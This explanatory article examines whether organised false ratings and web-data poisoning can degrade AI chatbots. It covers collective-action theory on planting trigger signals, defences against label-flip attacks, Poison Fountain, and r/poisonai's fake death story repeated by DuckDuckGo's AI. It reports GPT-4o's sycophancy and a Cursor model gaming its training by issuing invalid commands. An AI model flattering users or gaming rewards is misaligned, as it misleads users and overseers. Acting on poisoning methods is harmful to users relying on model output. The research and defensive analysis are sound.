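A few dozen people can teach a model to respond in a chosen way to a signal that hardly anyone else uses, but making the same model worse at everything may take more than a third of the people who supply its data. These estimates come from the theory of algorithmic collective action, which studies groups who coordinate changes to their data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues developed it in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), mainly for freelancers, drivers and other workers whom platforms manage by algorithm. The theory deals with classifiers, models that assign a label to each input, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

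### The theory

Suppose each person contributes one example to a firm's training data. An example has features, such as the text of a résumé, and a label, such as "web developer". A share α of the people form a collective and edit their examples by a common rule. The firm then trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is the distribution of ordinary examples and P* is the distribution of edited ones. S(α) is the collective's success at its chosen aim. The smallest α that achieves a given level of success is the critical mass.

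One possible aim is to plant a signal. Members add an unusual feature to their examples, change the label to a target label, and hope that the classifier learns to connect the two. S(α) is then the probability that the classifier gives the target label when someone adds the signal to an ordinary example. If the firm trains the best possible classifier for the mixture, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α

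Here ξ is the share of ordinary examples that already contain the signal. Δ measures how strongly those examples favour a different label, and equals the probability of their most common label minus the probability of the target label, or the largest such difference if the signal takes several forms. The last factor is the number of ordinary examples for each edited one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes ξ, Δ and this ratio as rarity, difficulty and mass. An imperfectly trained classifier weakens the guarantee, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in a 2024 revision.

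### A rare signal and a common one

Suppose a million people contribute one example each. Of the ordinary examples that contain the signal, 80 per cent have another label and 20 per cent have the target label, so Δ is 0.6. The last column of the table shows how many members are enough to guarantee 90 per cent success according to the formula. The middle column shows how many are needed in the simplest case, where all examples with the signal are otherwise identical and the classifier picks the more common label.

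| Ordinary examples with the signal | Members needed in the simplest case | Members who guarantee 90 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 7 | 60 |
| 50,000 in a million | about 29,000 | about 231,000 |
| All of them | just over 375,000 | about 857,000 |

With the rare signal, seven members are enough to make the target the majority label, as seven protesters were in the earlier example about a minority language. With the common signal, about 40,000 ordinary examples have the other label and 10,000 have the target, so sixty members would not change the majority.

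The bottom row resembles the situation of protesters trying to reverse the ratings on every subject. Even in the simplest case, they would need 37.5 per cent of the data, as coordinated saboteurs did in the earlier voting example.

The formula gives a group size that guarantees success, so smaller groups may also succeed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, derived a similar guarantee and tested it on a simulated platform where a million people rate cars. A group wanted the platform to label certain SUVs "poor". The guarantee required about 10 per cent of users, but in the simulation just under 5 per cent were enough.

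### Résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. The simulated members inserted a typographical mark in their résumés that no other résumé contained and changed the label to a target skill. The researchers then added the mark to all the résumés not used for training and counted how often the model predicted that skill.

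The collective succeeded consistently with well under 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. But when members could edit only the text, they had to control about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target label, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, they could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction.

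Two further results support the theory. When the researchers replaced some of the other labels at random, the text-only group succeeded more easily because the data contained weaker competing patterns. Training the model for longer also helped the collective, so training a model well doesn't by itself protect a firm against a planted signal.

Similarly, music fans cannot change a streaming service's model directly, but they can change the playlists it learns from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes work with Celestine Mendler-Dünner on how fans might promote a song by coordinating where they place it in their playlists. Baumann presents this as a way to make recommendations fairer to emerging artists. Like chatbot raters, the fans don't create the content themselves, but they have an advantage over people trying to sabotage a model in general because everyone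 knows which song to promote.

### Members who make mistakes

The original résumé experiment assumed that every member followed the plan perfectly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with members who misunderstood their instructions. Some inserted the wrong character, for example, and in one version these members also gave their résumés a random label. In that version, the success of a collective that supplied 0.5 per cent of the data fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 60 per cent as more members made mistakes.

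A smaller group could do better than a larger one that made more mistakes. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, a collective of 0.25 per cent (50 members) with 10 per cent in error outperformed one of 0.5 per cent (100 members) with 40 per cent in error. About 45 correct members achieved more than about 60, so the mistaken members must have done active harm. The model probably confused their characters with the correct one and learned from their random labels. Mistakes in the text alone did much less damage.

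A plan to mark down good answers requires every member to recognise a good answer, so members can make mistakes even though pressing a button seems harder to get wrong than editing a résumé. Someone who mistakes a bad answer for a good one and marks it down gives the vendor an accurate rating.

### Several groups at once

Separate groups can ruin each other's plans without knowing it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups plant signals in the same résumé data. Groups that succeeded nearly every time on their own could fall to a success rate of about 25 per cent when both acted. As expected, groups clashed when they attached different labels to the same character. They also clashed when they used different characters, because the model's software for splitting up text treated those characters as identical, which ordinary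 users could not have foreseen.

The same researchers simulated groups of 10, 20 and 50 people who gave chosen films the highest or lowest possible rating. Two groups helped each other when both promoted films or both demoted them, but they hindered each other when one promoted and the other demoted, even though the researchers had built the groups around people with very different tastes. By analogy, protesters who mark down a chatbot's good answers might undo the work of people who use honest ratings to get better answers in their own language.

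Karan and colleagues also describe a "broad based demoter", a group that wants a system to perform badly across the board. This group most closely matches the saboteur who marks every good answer as bad, but the researchers left it out of their experiments.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Groups that attach the same label to the same signal count as one large group. Groups with unrelated signals don't help each other, so if a movement splits into ten equal groups with different aims, each has a tenth of the power. Equal groups that attach different labels to the same signal lose any guarantee of success. In one simulation, four groups controlled 40 per cent of 500,000 records. Their average guaranteed success was 97 per cent if they were of similar size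 and shared a target, but close to zero if they had different targets.

The 2026 paper also shows that removing an existing association is harder than planting a rare one, because everyone outside the group keeps supplying data that supports the existing one. Saboteurs who mark down good answers face this problem, since honest users keep rating those answers highly.

### Training that protects privacy

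Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that a group's success also depends on how the firm trains its model. Differentially private training, for example, limits how much any single data point can change the model and adds random noise. This makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether a particular person's data was used to train it.

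Differential privacy also makes collective action harder. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) tested this on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank marketing records. In every case, stronger privacy protection raised the critical mass. It also made the firm's own model less accurate, which is a drawback to using it as a defence against protesters. The paper found no specific evidence that companies use it for this purpose. It also suggests that people might be more willing to join a protest if they believe the noise hides what they did.

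### What this means for ratings

These results favour protesters with a narrow, shared aim. If 10,000 people spread their false ratings evenly over 1,000 subjects, each subject gets ratings from only ten people, rather than the 10,000 it would get if they all chose the same one. The slogan "make the AI worse" leaves open which subject to choose, which answers to mark down and what the model should output instead.

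Saboteurs with such a broad aim can still coordinate somewhat by agreeing to vote for the answers most people consider worse. This helps far less than choosing a rare signal, which reduced the number of members needed in the table from hundreds of thousands to a handful.

A rare signal is easy to plant because few people use it, but for the same reason few people will ever see the result. This doesn't matter to the freelancers, who put the mark in their own résumés and benefit when the model reads them. Protesters against a chatbot, however, have to wait for other people to ask the right question. A small group might change what a model says about an obscure subject, but changing its answers to questions that millions of people ask requires far more members.

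The numbers in the table are also not estimates for ChatGPT or Claude, because several of the theory's assumptions fail for chatbot ratings. The most important of these assumptions is that the firm trains on everything it receives. When Meta's team decided not to use the thumbs-down for its chatbot characters, it reduced α to zero for that button, however many people pressed it. Partial filtering can also lower α. If protesters give 1 per cent of all ratings, and the vendor keeps half of the honest ratings but only a tenth of the false ones, the protesters' share of the training data falls to 0.2 per cent.

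The theory also assumes that members of a collective can freely edit their own examples. Raters cannot write the answers they rate, and in experiments this greatly limited the false claims they could plant.

Another assumption is that members are a random sample of the population. People who join a protest against AI probably differ from other users in what they ask and how often. If many are illustrators, for example, they may strongly influence answers about illustration but barely affect answers about tax. Battiloro and colleagues show that their 2026 results still hold when groups differ somewhat from the population, but with weaker guarantees.

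The theory covers classifiers, which learn directly from the labels that people supply, but not the extra step of a reward model. Solanki and colleagues leave open whether groups would have the most influence over pretraining, fine-tuning or preference data. The theory can therefore show that broad sabotage needs many more people than a narrow plan, but not how many users of a real chatbot would have to take part.

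### Why anyone would join

Even if enough people want a protest to succeed, each may prefer to leave the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson made this free-rider problem famous in the 1960s, and Hardt and colleagues adapted his argument to algorithms. Suppose that joining costs a person c, in effort or risk, and that each member gets a benefit equal to the collective's success, S(α). Non-members get part of this benefit, γS(α), where γ is between 0 and 1. It is then worth joining only if

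S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If c is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once success passes 20 per cent. Above that level the group can sustain itself, because everyone else also has a reason to join. If outsiders get 95 per cent of the benefit, success would have to exceed 200 per cent, which is impossible.

For the freelancers, γ is close to zero because only a résumé with the mark gets the better label. For protesters against a chatbot, γ is close to one because if the vendor changes course, everyone who wanted that outcome benefits, including those who never gave a false rating. A purely self-interested person would therefore never join, however large the group became. Members also take risks that others avoid, such as losing their account.

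People are not purely self-interested, and they sign petitions and vote in large elections even though they could leave it to others. A false rating takes a second, and some people would enjoy giving it or feel a duty to take part. The free-rider problem is probably more serious for a campaign that needs thousands of ratings from each member over many months.

According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Karan and colleagues discuss, small groups of similar people overcome such problems more easily if they can punish members who don't cooperate. Raters can hardly do this, because neither the organiser nor other members can see whether someone gave false ratings, honest ones or none at all.

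### Members cannot see whether it works

People usually want to know whether a protest can succeed before they risk anything for it. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the original formula depends on quantities the members don't know, and propose that members estimate these quantities by pooling their data. This worked fairly well on the simulated car platform, because the members at least knew the total number of users. Chatbot users would have to guess how many ratings the vendor receives on a subject, how many it keeps and how much weight it gives them.

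A group can measure its success afterwards more easily if its aim is specific. If it wants a chatbot to repeat a particular false claim, and the new version does so half the time, members can detect this by asking a couple of dozen questions. If the group wants the chatbot to get worse in general, the change may be harder to detect. For example, if the share of good answers fell from 80 to 77 per cent, members would have to judge roughly 2,900 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard.

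Even then, protesters wouldn't know the cause. Researchers can train one model with the altered data and another without it, but protesters see only the version the vendor releases, which differs from the last one in many other ways. Their ratings might have held back a model that still improved, while a model that got worse might be the result of the vendor's own mistake, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. So members get little encouragement to continue, and organisers cannot learn which of their instructions had any effect.

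## How vendors dilute, detect and undo bad feedback

Vendors need protection against bad ratings even if nobody protests, because honest raters also misread answers and press the wrong button. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that 5 to 20 per cent of labels in most human preference data are reversed. Many defences against such errors also work against sabotage, but each has a drawback.

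### Judging raters by their record

A vendor can look at everything a user has submitted instead of judging each rating separately. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this at Meta with a model that learned to recognise toxic messages. The model had only 200 training examples, about ten from each simulated user. When half the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, the model's error rate was 31 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when everyone was honest.

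The best defence was to train models on part of the data and compare their predictions with the labels in the rest. All labels were discarded from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, and then suspicious labels were removed from the remaining users. This reduced the error rate to 12 per cent, compared with 19 per cent when labels were judged one at a time.

Only 54 per cent of the examples the best defence removed were bad, so it also discarded a lot of honest work. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4 to 5 per cent. One of the six kinds of troll defeated every method, and most of the filters did more harm than good against it.

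Judging users by their record also requires enough ratings from each person, and most chatbot users rarely rate anything. Privacy protection can make this kind of check harder too. Anthropic, for example, would presumably have to check a user's record before it separates ratings from user IDs.

These defences don't have to be perfect. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of public sites where visitors vote on language models, judges each defence by how much it raises the cost of an attack.

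### Comparing raters with each other

If several people rate the same answer, a vendor can estimate who is reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, then adjusts how strongly each comparison affects training. According to the paper, very few public datasets contain several ratings of each item. Chatbot users seldom rate the same answer either, so a vendor would have to compare ratings of similar answers or pay people to check a sample.

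Nie and colleagues tested whether such checks are worthwhile for Meta's chatbot characters by having three annotators judge each pair of answers. A reward model trained only on unanimous judgements was right 70.9 per cent of the time on a test set where all three annotators agreed. Training on one randomly chosen judgement per pair gave 71 per cent, so the extra checking did not improve training. It did improve testing, because a test based on single judgements could barely distinguish trained reward models from an untrained one.

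Removing unreliable raters also changes whose opinions count. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing preference data, the majority's verdict on what was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argues that many of the answers annotators give do not express real preferences. Even so, a vendor that filters raters this way may change what its model learns to treat as harmful.

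A vendor could instead design its training so that nobody gains by lying, but the resulting model may satisfy raters much less. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with k raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. Their proof uses a classic theorem that, roughly, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

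The researchers propose a partial remedy based on the median. Suppose five people think a chatbot's formality should be 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If the last person claims to want 58, the mean jumps from 6 to 16, but the median stays at 6. However, the method has to estimate each person's preferences separately, which again requires many ratings per person.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

If a vendor knows what share of labels is reversed at random, it can correct for them without finding them. Random reversals pull every preference towards an even split, and the vendor can undo this:

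corrected share = ½ + (observed share − ½) / (1 − 2e)

Here e is the share of reversed ratings. If 68 per cent of ratings favour answer A and 20 per cent are reversed, the corrected share is 80 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a version of this correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The correction fails when half the ratings are reversed, because the formula divides by zero and the ratings contain no information.

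With this correction, the vendor in the example needs about 3.8 times as many ratings to be as certain as it would be if they were all correct. It also has to guess e. If it assumes 20 per cent when every rating is honest, it will estimate a true preference of 80 per cent as 100 per cent.

Newer methods estimate which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model being trained to check each comparison. If training has already moved the model strongly towards the answer the rater rejected, the method treats the label as probably reversed and trains mostly in the opposite direction. If the model favours neither answer, the method treats the comparison more like a tie.

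They randomly reversed some of the labels used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how often another model preferred its answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50 per cent means equally good. ROPO is an older method that repeatedly filters out suspicious comparisons.

| Labels reversed | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
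| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 46.9–51.9% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 46.3–48.8% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 35.0–43.8% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 26.9–38.8% |

The test had only 80 questions, which may explain why two methods appear to do better with more false labels, but the larger differences are still informative. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, two methods beat ordinary training on the original labels, while four others also proposed for unreliable preferences did much worse.

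PLC-DPO succeeded even though it could not reliably tell which labels were false. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, it rated a reversed comparison as more suspicious than an untouched one about 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The method may mistake honest corrections for errors. If a model consistently misrepresents a minority's customs, members of that minority who rate its answers truthfully will contradict it, just as saboteurs do. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when the model and the version it started from share errors.

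Deliberately chosen false labels are harder to handle than random ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes removing the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had reversed them, without trying to find out whether anyone has. The researchers reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons, which they call a severe stress test, and measured how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on correct data.

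When the attacker reversed the most damaging comparisons, the method cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. That test favoured the method, which removed exactly the comparisons the attacker had reversed. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, a version of the method reduced the distance by only 9.3 per cent compared with similar training that kept all the data. The vendor must also estimate the maximum number of false labels it might face. If the estimate is too low, the mathematical guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the vendor throws away more good data. In smaller attacks, the method's side effects could outweigh its benefit.

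All these experiments used simulated errors and models far smaller than the leading chatbots. They show that a vendor can limit the damage when a large share of ratings are false, but not how well any company's defences would work against real protesters.

### Signals that users do not control

A vendor can also make user ratings matter less by relying on other evidence. For Meta's characters, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They also removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character at 3 per cent of the conversations in the training set. Meta introduced these limits to keep the data varied, but they also make it harder for any one group to dominate it.

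A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, and false ratings cannot change the result. But no such check exists for whether a poem is moving or advice is tactful. Paid annotators can judge these things, but they may not share users' tastes. AI judges are cheaper but have biases, such as favouring longer answers.

Safety rewards can offset some bad feedback too. Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely gave hearts when Meta's chatbot properly refused a request. Filtering out ratings that discouraged safe behaviour helped only marginally, so they kept hostile examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward. Reducing the weight given to hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 also helped. The chatbot's helpfulness score then fell by 4 per cent instead of 16, and it still received 9.7 per cent more hearts than before.

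### Testing before release

Testing can catch problems that filters miss. Nie and colleagues compared each new version with the current one for a week, typically giving the new version to 10 per cent of users. The reward model scored one version above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on internal conversations. In the live test, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. It then set a limit of 65 per cent on these win rates and began treating a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning.

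These tests take time and detect only what the vendor measures. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a test of general knowledge barely registered the planted falsehoods. If the vendor releases a bad version anyway, it can restore the previous one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

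The new version complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's checks had not prevented the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It trusted the users' reactions and released the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

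By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later promised to test for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

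Protesters can take some encouragement from this. Ratings apparently helped change a widely used model, and the vendor's checks missed the change. One of those checks had the same weakness as the training because it also relied on what users liked.

However, the episode is weak evidence that sabotage would work. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the ratings were insincere. Many people like to be agreed with, so their honest ratings pushed the model in the same direction, which scattered false ratings would not do. OpenAI had also chosen to use the ratings and give them enough weight to matter, and it reversed the change within days. Nobody can tell from its account how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once.

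The quick reversal was possible because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations. A planted claim about an obscure subject could remain in a model much longer. Restoring an old model also removes any improvements in the new one and leaves the false ratings in the vendor's stored data. The next round of training could repeat the problem unless the vendor excludes those ratings or gives them less weight.

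### How much ratings count now

OpenAI's two accounts give no figure for the weight of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before or after the update. Anthropic's and Google's user pages on how they handle feedback give no figure either, so a protester cannot learn from these documents how much a thumbs-down counts in today's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Meta has published more. Han and colleagues give exact weights for the heart reactions, but only for experimental versions of the chatbot. Nie and colleagues give no numerical weight for Meta's chatbot characters, where thumbs-up predictions were used only to help rank candidate answers.

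User responses may count for much more in Cursor's coding assistant, which learns from them directly. Jackson and colleagues do not publish the weights, and their reported results concern behaviour, such as whether users keep the assistant's edits, rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They also say the signal is noisy enough to require large batches of data, which makes a few false responses less likely to matter.

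### Is the cost of filtering a success?

A defender of sabotage could argue that it succeeds even if the vendor catches it, because filters cost money and remove honest data. Suppose that a vendor is so worried about sabotage that it discards 30 million of its 100 million ratings, all of them honest. Under the invented formula used earlier, it loses

$1 million × log₂(100/70) ≈ $515,000

The threat alone would then have cost the vendor as much as users withholding 30 million ratings. That loss is only about 2 per cent of the $26.6 million all the ratings were worth.

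Discarding data can also have unexpected side effects. Cursor used to leave examples out of training if its model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. No saboteur was involved, but a badly designed filter against sabotage could create similar loopholes.

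But protesters cannot claim credit for the whole cost, because vendors would need most of these defences anyway to deal with careless raters and sincere but misleading feedback. Meta, for example, stopped using the thumbs-down for its characters without any protest campaign. Only the extra spending that sabotage causes could count as a success, and outsiders cannot measure it.

Attacks also help researchers build better defences. The method that removes the most damaging comparisons relies on a mathematical property that Yang and colleagues had already used to design attacks. Meta and OpenAI tightened their checks after accidental failures, and they could also learn from sabotage if they noticed it. Once researchers publish a defence, every vendor can use it, so a repeated campaign may become less effective and cost vendors less to resist.

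The argument from filtering costs is therefore stronger for a threat that makes a vendor overreact than for a long campaign of false ratings. But instead of building an elaborate filter, a vendor that fears sabotage can save money by ignoring all thumbs-down ratings, including honest ones.

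## What organised poisoning campaigns have achieved

Opponents of AI have put false material into a public web archive and, at least once, into a search engine's answers. The two best-known campaigns of 2026, Poison Fountain and r/poisonai, both used web pages rather than ratings, and neither is known to have made a commercial model worse or won a concession from a vendor.

A campaign can get false material into a dataset or a search result, change a model, impose a cost on the vendor, or win a concession from it. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next. For example, a false page may sit in an archive that no vendor uses, and a vendor may pay for better filters even though its model never changed.

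### Looking for campaigns of false ratings

In a broad study by Zhang and colleagues of what opponents of AI discuss doing on Reddit, 151 of the 3,312 posts about concrete actions (4.6 per cent) concerned data poisoning, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own forum. The count excludes most posts about Nightshade, a tool for poisoning images, because the researchers put them in a separate category. It includes posts that only discussed a tool or asked how to use it. When the researchers looked more closely at 465 threads about nine tools, they found only 57 in which someone claimed to have deployed one.

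The study reports no campaign of false chatbot ratings, but none of its 62 search patterns concerned ratings or feedback. To estimate what the search had missed, the researchers checked 2,000 random posts it had not picked up, and 31 described a concrete action. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 14,000 missed actions, more than four times as many as the search found. The study also covered only Reddit, so it would have missed a campaign on Discord or X.

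A campaign of false ratings would be hard to document because only the vendor can see its ratings, whereas anyone can look up a page in a public web archive. Outsiders might find the posts that recruited participants, but they could not check how many ratings those participants gave or whether the vendor kept them.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a service that supplies faulty text and code for AI companies to train on by mistake. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it launched in early January 2026. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. The insider also argued that nobody can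 stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so only weapons are left.

Website owners take part by setting up their servers to send material from the service to AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. The service generates new material for each request.

The campaign depends heavily on one developer, who runs the service and created its Reddit forum in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote 53.6 per cent of the forum's posts and 22.9 per cent of its 3,182 comments. Most other participants promoted the service, discussed it or questioned it. Between February and June the developer announced 11 new versions, and each took effect on every participating website without the owners having to do anything.

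Because the service produces all the material, members cannot garble it or pursue conflicting aims, as can happen in larger groups. But if the developer loses interest, the supply stops for everyone. People who give false ratings have no such service.

### Faulty code that looks normal

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026, and three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 109 of the 164 code samples (66.5 per cent) and 110 of the 158 text samples (69.6 per cent). One program was valid code but did the opposite of what it should have when a value was missing. A sports report described a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros, which doesn't exist. They found no defects in the remaining third, so an AI company that collected the service's output would get some usable material too.

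The researchers then ran the code through the public filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters passed 93.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0 per cent of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where many programmers publish their work. Filtering barely reduced the share of faulty code, from 66.5 to 65.2 per cent, because the filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it works.

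However, the test assumed that somebody had first uploaded the code to a public repository. StarCoder2's training data came from such repositories, whereas Poison Fountain gives its code to crawlers that visit ordinary websites.

The text had less consistent results. The table shows how much of it passed the filters used to build three public datasets, compared with two kinds of genuine material.

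| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The false text passed the filters more often than unfiltered web pages did in two of the three cases, but mainly because only 28 per cent of those pages were in English. Most of the false text imitates technical documentation, and the filters treated it much as they treated real documentation. They rejected some of it because of its format, but none because it was false.

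### What reached the archive

A faulty page can affect a model only if a crawler stores it. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, the public web archive, and only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain. All 564 date from the crawls of January to June 2026.

The other 550 came from two tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. One of them, Nepenthes, produced 495 of these documents, as well as the only page the researchers found when they searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb. Poison Fountain could not have appeared there, because that version of FineWeb ended with the June 2025 crawls.

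All of these documents came from websites run by the developers of the three tools. The researchers also checked a website that someone else had connected to Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it. So Common Crawl collected the developers' own pages, but its archive provides no evidence that volunteers added anything.

### Why this does not show that a model got worse

Companies that use Common Crawl's raw data decide what to keep. The four sets of filters in the study are public, but the large vendors have their own, which outsiders cannot test. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so their evidence that poison can change a model comes from other researchers' attacks.

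Fourteen documents would probably be too few anyway. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were not enough to plant a hidden behaviour, although all of them trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase. In Poison Fountain, by contrast, each defect that the researchers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. This variety makes the material hard to trace, since searching the web for a known error finds nothing, but it also means that no falsehood is repeated often enough for a model to learn it easily. The errors are more like false ratings scattered at random, and a model is trained on far more correct code that contradicts them.

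The real number of documents could be much higher than 14. AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so one of them may have stored thousands of faulty pages. If many of those pages shared a pattern, such as reversing the two branches of a program, a model might learn it even though no two programs were the same. Nobody outside the companies can rule this out. But the campaign's supporters cannot name any model it has damaged, although 39.5 per cent of the forum's threads contain a claim that the service works.

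### The president who died of rabies

The Reddit community r/poisonai had a more visible success. Since January 2026, its members have been posting absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, and replying to each other as if the stories were true. According to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide), the community had 45,000 subscribers, and one of its stories claimed that American food regulators had ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup.

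One of its favourite stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In a longer version that circulated in June, Vance bit Trump, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the president that the bite would give him superpowers, and Trump died on 7 June.

By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature, which writes a short answer above the search engine's ordinary results, was stating as fact that Trump had died of rabies on that date. It cited an article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

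The WKNA49 article seems to have mattered a great deal. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes the site as fake news, apparently written largely by AI, and suggests that its article served as confirmation of the Reddit posts. If so, an automated system turned a joke into a news report, which DuckDuckGo's AI then treated as evidence. People can make the same mistake, as Tom's Guide did when it called WKNA49 an official news channel.

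It is less clear how many people saw the answer without looking for it. In a screenshot that circulated online, the user had asked when Trump died of rabies, which few people would ask unless they already knew the story. But Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, reported that the answer also appeared when people asked whether the president was dead. That would be more serious, because someone who had only heard a rumour might ask that.

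### Retrieval or training?

The error almost certainly came from retrieval, not from a model that had learned the story. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist searches the web, writes an answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. The false answer followed this pattern and linked to the false article.

The dates also suggest that the false answer came from retrieval. DuckDuckGo's AI features use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, according to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026). Zhang and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.4 mini from 17 March 2026, almost three months before the invented death. Dellinger doesn't identify the model that wrote the false answer, but a model of that age could have obtained information about events on 7 June only through retrieval.

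DuckDuckGo's response supports the same conclusion. The company complained that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, corrected the result and planned further updates. It could not have corrected the result by retraining the model, which belonged to another company, but it could have changed which pages its system used or blocked the answer.

Some reports describe the case as data poisoning. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, refers to "poisoned training or input data", which leaves open whether the error came from training or retrieval. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to damage a model, because an error that comes from retrieval doesn't change the model.

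Nobody has published how long the error lasted. It cannot have begun before the story appeared, on about 7 June, and it was present by 25 June. Tom's Guide found that the false answer no longer appeared, but its article has no date. Gray wrote on 19 August that the error had lasted "for some time" and seemed to have been corrected. It could therefore have lasted from a few hours to about ten weeks.

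The campaign achieved its aim of showing that AI systems repeat nonsense. Its false claim appeared in a search result, and the campaign made news in several countries. But it affected a single answer on an absurd subject, where no genuine reports of the president's death from rabies competed with the false one. The same posts would have had more trouble changing an answer about, say, the symptoms of rabies, which thousands of reliable pages describe.

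### Two older precedents

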